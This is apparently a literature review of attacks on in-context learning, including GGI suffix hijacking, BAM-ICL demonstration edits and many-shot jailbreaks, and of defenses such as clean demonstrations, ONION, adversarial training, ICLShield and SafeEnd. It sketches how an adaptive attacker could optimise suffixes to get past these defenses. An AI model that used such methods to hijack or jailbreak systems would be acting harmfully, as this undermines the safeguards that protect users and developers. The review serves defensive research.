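Anwar and colleagues suggest that large transformers may learn different methods of in-context learning when trained from different random seeds, even though they perform equally well on ordinary prompts. They acknowledge that the models could instead use the same method with differently arranged weights. Poor transfer is compatible with both explanations, because an attack found by gradients may exploit details of one model's weights that have little to do with its overall method.

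They also took the attacks that their formula produces for the linear transformer and tried them on the GPT-2-style models. The predictions became much less accurate, but they didn't move to the value the attacker wanted. An attack can therefore disrupt another model without hijacking it, and a study that measures only accuracy would count this as successful transfer.

These experiments show that an attack can fail to transfer even between models with the same architecture, training procedure and ordinary performance. GGI succeeded on several models, but it ran a new search for each, so its success is weak evidence that a suffix found on one model would work on another. The experiments can't establish that the suffixes would fail to transfer, however, because Anwar and colleagues trained small models on one artificial task. Language models learn from overlapping collections of human text,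 which may give them common weaknesses. Zou and colleagues found suffixes for harmful requests that worked on language models they hadn't used in their search.

### BAM-ICL and the case for easy transfer

The best results for transfer between language models come from Chu and colleagues, whose attack, BAM-ICL, replaces words in the demonstrations. A fixed budget limits the total change to the model's numerical representations of the words. The attack first alters all the demonstrations together on sample data to find how much of the budget each position should get. When real demonstrations then arrive one at a time, it alters each one using its position's share and converts the altered representations back into actual words.

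On SST-2 with three demonstrations, BAM-ICL had a success rate of 47.32% against OPT-1.3B (2022) with its uneven budget, compared with 37.92% when the budget was split equally among the demonstrations. An attack that could change all three demonstrations at once reached 70.18%.

The method relies on gradients, so Chu and colleagues' claim that it needs only black-box access depends on whether edits made on one model transfer to another.

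The paper's most direct evidence on transfer between models is a test that took edits to the demonstrations made on OPT-1.3B and applied them to LLaMA2 (2023) and OPT-13B (2022). The table shows how far the success rate dropped. OLID is a collection of tweets labeled for offensive language.

| Dataset | To LLaMA2, 4 demonstrations | To OPT-13B, 4 demonstrations | To LLaMA2, 8 demonstrations | To OPT-13B, 8 demonstrations |
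|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6.3 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| AG News | 10.4 | 8.3 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| OLID | 6.6 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 3.7 |

The drops in success rate are small, and always smaller within the OPT family than on LLaMA2. How much of its original success rate the attack kept is harder to determine, because Chu and colleagues don't explain how they "selected" the demonstrations or give the original success rate for them. Elsewhere they report rates of up to 48.12% on SST-2 and 25.79% on AG News for OPT-1.3B with four demonstrations. If the selected demonstrations started from those rates and the drops are in percentage points, the attack lost about 13% of its original success rate on SST-2 and 40% on AG News when transferred to LLaMA2.

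The researchers also took demonstrations edited using an OPT model and tested them on DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model from December 2024, through its public interface. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the realistic case in which an attacker can't see inside the target model. They report a "similar" success rate but don't give the figure.

Another result that the paper presents as transfer reuses only the division of the budget, which was worked out on an OPT model and then used to attack GPT2-XL. With three altered words per demonstration, success rates were 93% on both models with four demonstrations, and 99% and 97% with eight. The altered words themselves weren't reused, so this doesn't show that altered demonstrations transfer. The rates are also hard to reconcile with the 37% to 53% that the paper reports for BAM-ICL on SST-2 in its main comparison of OPT models.

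### Why BAM-ICL's edits might transfer

In Chu and colleagues' own examples, the edits change the meaning of the demonstrations, although they say the edits preserve it. One clean demonstration calls a film "excruciatingly unfunny" and has the label "negative". The attack changes the phrase to "wonderfully hilarious" but keeps the label. Limiting how far the representation moves doesn't rule out such a swap, because opposites such as "unfunny" and "hilarious" appear in similar contexts, so a model can represent them similarly.

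In effect, the edited demonstrations have the wrong labels. Any model that learns from demonstrations could learn the reversed pattern, so transfer between models would be unsurprising. A suffix such as "NULL" has no comparable meaning for a second model to learn. BAM-ICL's results are therefore poor evidence about whether GGI's suffixes transfer between models, which Chu and colleagues didn't test.

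The attacks also differ in their goals. BAM-ICL's objective is only to make the correct answer less likely, although Chu and colleagues speak of outputs specified by the attacker. Similarly, ICLPoison, the attack in *Data Poisoning for In-Context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), aims to lower accuracy in general and has no target output, as Anwar and colleagues point out. He, Xu and colleagues tested it on GPT-4, and their results help show whether altered demonstrations can disrupt a closed model, but not whether an attacker can choose the answer.

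Chu and colleagues compared GGI with BAM-ICL on a single model. On AG News with four demonstrations, GGI was slightly more successful, which they attribute to its ability to alter every demonstration at once. They also tested both as jailbreaks on LLaMA-3.1 (2024), where jailbreaks succeeded 2.2% of the time without demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | GGI | BAM-ICL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
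| 4 | 24.4% | 17.4% |
| 12 | 31.7% | 43.6% |

BAM-ICL outperforms earlier work only with 12 demonstrations, although the BAM-ICL paper says it does so consistently. The paper's GGI figures with 2 and 4 demonstrations are also less than half those Qiang and colleagues report for LLaMA3.1-8b-Instruct, from the same starting rate. The two groups may have used different demonstrations or search settings. The size of the effect seems to depend heavily on details of the setup.

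### Larger models and longer prompts

The evidence on whether larger models resist the attack better is mixed. On movie reviews and news, Qiang and colleagues found more resistance in the larger of two OPT models, but their results for LLaMA were less consistent. Chu and colleagues compared four OPT models. On SST-2 with 12 demonstrations, BAM-ICL's success rate fell from 52.71% for OPT-1.3B to 47.55% for OPT-6.7B, 44.78% for OPT-13B and 42.14% for OPT-30B. The rate also fell with each increase in model size on AG News and OLID, and with three demonstrations.

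In *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues found that models with more layers better resist misleading context, while Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding layers. Both studies used simplified models.

Both findings could be right because the attacks differ. Li and colleagues studied factually correct but unhelpful context, made up of examples that resemble the query but have the opposite label. A deeper model may be better at working out the true rule from such examples. Anwar and colleagues' attacker can change the inputs to any values and searches for new values against each model, so the attack on a deeper model is built for that model's weights.

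Anwar and colleagues also found that longer prompts made the models more robust when the attacker altered a fixed number of demonstrations, but that length made almost no difference when the attacker altered a fixed proportion. GGI adds a suffix to every demonstration, so if language models behave the same way, a longer prompt wouldn't protect a developer against it.

In Chu and colleagues' results, a 23-fold increase in parameters brings a modest gain of about 10 percentage points. They tested only a single model family from 2022, and its largest model in the comparison has 30 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3.

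## Defenses and how far they have been tested

Qiang and colleagues defend against their own attack by adding an equal number of unaltered demonstrations of the same task before or after the altered ones. This defense needs no access to the model's weights.

The 2025 version of their paper measures the result with a performance recovery rate, the share of the lost accuracy that a defense restores:

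`recovery = (defended accuracy − attacked accuracy) / (clean accuracy − attacked accuracy)`

With four clean demonstrations from SST-2, OPT-6.7b (2022) got 93.8% of negative reviews right. The attack cut this to 2.0% and the defense raised it to 56.0%, so the recovery rate, or the share of lost accuracy restored, is (56.0 − 2.0) / (93.8 − 2.0) = 58.8%. This rate makes the defense look better than it is, because the model still gets 44% of negative reviews wrong. The calculation also ignores positive reviews, so a useless defense that made the model answer "negative" every time would score (100 − 2.0) / (93.8 − 2.0) = 106.8%.

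A defender who has four trusted examples could also delete the four altered ones, which would remove every suffix no matter which tokens the attacker chose. Adding examples makes more sense when the defender can't edit the rest of the prompt or doesn't know which demonstrations to distrust.

### Before or after the altered demonstrations

The 2024 version of the paper gives attack success rates for both positions, with four altered demonstrations. It also tests ONION, a 2020 filter that removes words that look out of place.

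| Model and dataset | No defense | Clean ones first | Clean ones last | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (2019), SST-2 | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| OPT-6.7b (2022), SST-2 | 98.2% | 44.9% | 52.5% | 59.3% |
| LLaMA-7b (2023), SST-2 | 100% | 49.1% | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| GPT2-XL, AG News | 99.1% | 75.5% | 80.5% | 83.7% |
| OPT-6.7b, AG News | 65.6% | 23.5% | 22.5% | 14.1% |
| LLaMA-7b, AG News | 82.8% | 42.2% | 88.2% | 9.8% |

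These rates again seem to include queries whose correct label is the target, so a defended model should score near 50% on SST-2, not 0%. LLaMA-7b's 49.1% could mean that it is classifying reviews correctly again, but random guessing would also give about 50%. The recovery rate is more informative here because it at least uses accuracy.

For sentiment, clean demonstrations usually work better when they come first. The difference is largest for LLaMA-7b, where putting them last had almost no effect. On AG News, putting them last raised the attack's success rate on that model from 82.8% to 88.2%. Neither position helped GPT2-XL on movie reviews.

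Qiang and colleagues explain this with attention maps from LLaMA-7b, which show the model attending mostly to the earliest demonstrations. Clean demonstrations can correct the model's behavior if they come first, but they get too little attention to help if they follow altered ones.

The jailbreak results don't fit that explanation. On LLaMA3.1-8b-Instruct (2024) with 4 shots, placing clean demonstrations last cut the jailbreak success rate from 62.0% to 9.3%, while placing them first, the better position for sentiment, raised it slightly to 66.4%. The 2025 version also uses a benign instruction as a baseline, to compare the demonstrations with a simpler addition to the prompt.

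The meaning of "clean" in the jailbreak tests is also unclear. Qiang and colleagues define clean data as examples without adversarial tokens, drawn at random from the training set. That definition is enough for movie reviews, but an example of a harmful request without a suffix could still show a model complying. They do not say whether the answers in their clean demonstrations comply or refuse.

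The clean demonstrations probably contained refusals or harmless content rather than compliant answers. In the 2024 version, four compliant demonstrations without suffixes raised the success rate on LLaMA3-8b-chat from 21.0% to 61.0%, so adding four more to a similar model's prompt should not have cut the rate to 9.3%. If the clean demonstrations were refusals, the defense is close to In-Context Defense, which shows the model examples of harmful requests being refused. Wei, Wang and Wang introduced that defense in October 2023 alongside the In-Context Attack.

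### How stealthy the suffixes are

Qiang and colleagues call the suffixes imperceptible and argue that a perplexity filter would struggle to catch them. As evidence, they used LLaMA-7b to measure the average perplexity of 100 prompts built from Rotten Tomatoes. GGI's prompts scored only slightly above clean ones, while prompts with simulated typing errors scored much higher.

Average perplexity over whole prompts is a poor test of whether a filter could detect the attack, because perplexity depends on the average surprise per token, which a few odd tokens barely change. Suppose a 150-token prompt has a perplexity of 30, and the attacker adds four tokens to which the model gives a probability of 1 in 20,000 each. The prompt's perplexity rises to about 36. A filter that checked only that figure might let the prompt through, but one that checked each token would find four with unusually low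 probability. Averaging over 100 prompts hides more, since a filter has to judge each prompt separately and the average doesn't show how many altered prompts score above the range of clean ones.

ONION checks individual words, discarding any whose removal makes the rest of the text sufficiently less surprising. According to the paper, its attack would be hard for ONION to detect, and ONION did fail on SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes with GPT2-XL and LLaMA-7b. But in the 2025 version, ONION recovered 77.6% of the lost accuracy for Vicuna-7b (2023) on SST-2, and in the 2024 version it cut the attack's success rate on LLaMA-7b from 82.8% to 9.8% on AG News. The attack's stealth therefore depends on the model and the dataset.

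ONION seems to have stopped the hijacking but left the model worse at recognizing technology, the target topic, perhaps because it also removed useful words from the articles. With ONION, the model answered "technology" for 9.8% of the AG News queries, though about a quarter of them are about technology. It therefore got at most 39.2% of the technology queries right, compared with 49.0% with clean demonstrations.

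### Attackers who know the defense

In all of these tests, the attacker chose the suffixes without expecting a defense. A real attacker may read about the defense first and search for suffixes that get past it. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, and it often defeats defenses that do well against fixed attacks.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a defense that another group published within about a month of GCG, the search method from which GGI descends. The defense had a certified guarantee, meaning a mathematical proof that it would withstand a defined class of attacks. It used a second model to detect the harmful instruction in a prompt. The paper shows that an instruction written by hand, without any optimization, got past the defense because the detector didn't recognize it as harmful. The guarantee assumed that the attacker would leave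 the harmful instruction in recognizable form, which an attacker doesn't have to do.

An adaptive version of GGI would be easy to set up. If `D` stands for the clean demonstrations that the defender adds at the end, the attacker could put them in the prompt during the search and minimize

`L = −log P(y_T | [I; C'; D; S(x_Q, _)])`

The attacker wouldn't know which examples the defender will pick, but could sum the loss over several random sets, much as GGI already uses several training queries. To get past ONION, the search could discard any candidate token that ONION would remove. Both changes would slow the search and might produce weaker suffixes, possibly much weaker ones. Qiang and colleagues report no tests of such changes, so their results show how well the defenses work against an attacker who doesn't expect them.

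### Training on attacked prompts

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the prompt. Anwar and colleagues tested it on their GPT-2-style transformers, which predict a number from 40 numerical demonstrations. At each training step, they ran a five-step gradient-based attack against the current model and trained it to give the correct answer anyway. They trained some models this way from the start, for 500,000 steps, and others for 100,000 steps after 500,000 steps of ordinary training. The two approaches worked about equally well, so a developer wouldn't need to train a model from scratch to use this defense.

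Adversarial training also protected models against attacks that differed from those used in training. Training on prompts with three altered demonstrations made models much more robust to prompts with seven, especially when the attacker altered inputs. Training against altered inputs helped a great deal when the attacker changed both inputs and labels, but only modestly when the attacker changed labels alone.

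Models trained against altered inputs lost little accuracy on clean prompts, while those trained against altered labels lost a moderate amount. Label training presumably reduced accuracy more because a model that resists extreme labels has to give each label less influence, even on clean prompts, where all the labels are correct.

Of these defenses, the one from Anwar and colleagues comes closest to having had an adaptive test on altered demonstrations. The defense is in the model's weights, so an attacker who computes gradients on the trained model is already searching for ways around it, and they appear to have tested their models this way. They caution that their task is much simpler than language. Seven of 40 demonstrations is also a small share to alter, whereas GGI alters all of them, though it changes each one less.

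For a language model, each training step would need its own search over tokens, which is much slower than adjusting numbers. Qiang and colleagues also point out that users of a model usually can't retrain it, so they prefer defenses that only change the prompt.

### Choosing demonstrations that counteract the attack

The 2024 version of the hijacking paper cites earlier work on defensive demonstrations as a model for its own defense. In November 2023, Mo and colleagues used such demonstrations against backdoors in a model's weights. Their method identifies the user's task, retrieves suitable examples and adds them to the query to counteract the trigger.

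*ICLShield* deals with backdoors in the demonstrations themselves, where some examples contain a trigger and carry the attacker's label. It reports that the methods of Mo and colleagues and of Wei and colleagues don't work well against these backdoors. It proposes a more careful way to choose the added examples.

The paper assumes that a model reading such a prompt learns two rules at once, the real task and the backdoor. Let `r` be how strongly the demonstrations favor the real task over the backdoor. Under the paper's assumptions, the probability that the attack succeeds is at most

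`1 / (r + 1)`

If the demonstrations support both rules equally, `r` is 1 and the bound is 50%. Each clean example multiplies `r` by how many times more likely its label is under the real task than under the backdoor. If each label is twice as likely under the real task, adding two examples raises `r` to 4 and lowers the bound to 20%, and adding four lowers it to about 6%. A clean example that fits both rules equally well leaves the bound unchanged.

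The defender therefore wants examples on which the two rules disagree. *ICLShield* picks half of its examples for their similarity to the poisoned demonstrations, since these are the most likely to trigger the backdoor rule, and half for the model's confidence in their correct labels. Across 11 open models and three tasks, it outperformed earlier defenses by an average of 26.02%. It also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where the defender had no access to the models' internals.

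This theory doesn't carry over to GGI, which leaves every label correct. A demonstration labeled "negative" is then evidence against the rule "always answer positive", so under the theory the attack should hardly work. Extra clean examples might still help, as Qiang and colleagues found, but for a different reason. An adaptive attacker would also have some influence over which clean examples *ICLShield* selects, because its selection rule depends partly on the wording of the poisoned demonstrations.

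Other researchers deliberately put adversarially altered examples into the prompt so that the model can learn to handle them. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, DARD, which Yu and colleagues designed for systems that retrieve their demonstrations from a collection. According to this paper, retrieval helps against altered queries but can make a model more vulnerable to altered demonstrations. DARD adds adversarially altered examples to the collection and requires no training.

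The finding about retrieval matters for controlling where demonstrations come from. A developer who writes four examples by hand can check them all, but a system that picks the closest matches from a large collection may use examples nobody has read.

Djilani and colleagues tried a similar idea on models that learn from tables of data given as context, gradually replacing the examples in the context with attacked ones. On a credit-scoring dataset, accuracy under attack rose from 9.9% to 41.2%. The test was demanding in that the attacker could see the model's weights and context, but the attacker altered only the query. The defense also assumes that the context is trustworthy, whereas a hijacking attack tampers with the context itself.

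*ICL-Evader* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested several defenses for text classifiers that use in-context learning. The paper's attacks also alter the query, and the attacker never sees the model or sends it test queries. In one attack, a toxic comment includes a claim that it is harmless. Adding demonstrations of such attacks to the prompt cut the success rate for toxic comments from 62.2% to 4.6% but lowered accuracy by 2.4%. In sentiment analysis, combining those demonstrations with a written warning reduced the success rate of false claims by 97.2%.

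Demonstrations that pair attacked examples with correct labels probably would not protect a model against GGI, because a prompt altered by GGI already contains odd tokens followed by correct labels and still hijacks the model. Such demonstrations may teach a model to ignore the same attack in a query, but GGI puts its suffixes in the demonstrations themselves.

Randomizing the prompt's separators, another defense that He and colleagues tested, may be more relevant. One of their attacks imitates the prompt's layout to obscure where the demonstrations end and the query begins, and randomizing the separators reduced that attack's success rate by up to 99.1%. An attacker who knows about this defense still can't predict which separators a given prompt will use. Changing the layout might also make GGI's suffixes less effective, since Qiang and colleagues kept the layout the same in their transfer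 tests between the two movie-review datasets. However, an attacker could respond by searching for suffixes over several layouts at once.

### A refusal placed after the query

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* proposes SafeEnd, a defense against jailbreaks that fill the prompt with harmful examples or build up to a harmful request over several turns. The defender adds one fixed demonstration, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after the user's query. The paper argues that harmful demonstrations affect the model much as a small amount of training on harmful examples would, and that the refusal counteracts this effect.

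Position made a very large difference. The table gives success rates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) for many-shot jailbreaking and for Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation. HarmBench, like AdvBench, is a standard set of harmful requests.

| Position of the refusal | Many-shot, HarmBench | Crescendo, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Crescendo, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
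| No defense | 63.5% | 77.0% | 74.8% | 86.2% |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | 71.5% | 69.0% | 80.3% |
| Among the harmful demonstrations | 42.5% | 55.8% | 51.2% | 63.0% |
| After the query | 4.2% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 0.0% |

This agrees with the jailbreak results for clean demonstrations, which also worked far better near the end of the prompt. The position of the demonstrations may matter more than their number. In-Context Defense, with ten safety examples, reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks on HarmBench only to 55.0%, about the same as a single refusal at the start. A perplexity filter left it at 56.5%, which is unsurprising because the harmful examples are ordinary fluent text.

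Results on harmless queries suggest that the model still answers the query even though the prompt now ends with a refusal of some other request. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 77.8% of a set of school math problems with the defense and 78.1% without it. Its refusal rate on harmless questions that sound dangerous rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%. In many-shot attacks on HarmBench, SafeEnd also reduced success rates from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o (2024) and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025).

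The paper is inconsistent about how many harmful demonstrations the undefended models were given. It reports a rate of 63.5% for the Llama model with 32 demonstrations, but also gives that figure as the model's peak, reached with 64. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it reports 39.5% with both 32 and 256. The defended rates stay low throughout that range, so the main finding doesn't depend on which counts are correct, but the size of the improvement at 32 demonstrations is unclear.

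None of the attacks in the SafeEnd experiments uses optimized suffixes, and the paper leaves "more adaptive adversaries" to future work. SafeEnd uses the same published refusal for every model and attack, so an attacker with white-box access could include it in the prompt while running GGI, without having to guess which examples the defender will add. SafeEnd also doesn't help against hijacked classification, because a refusal gives the model no information about whether a review is positive.
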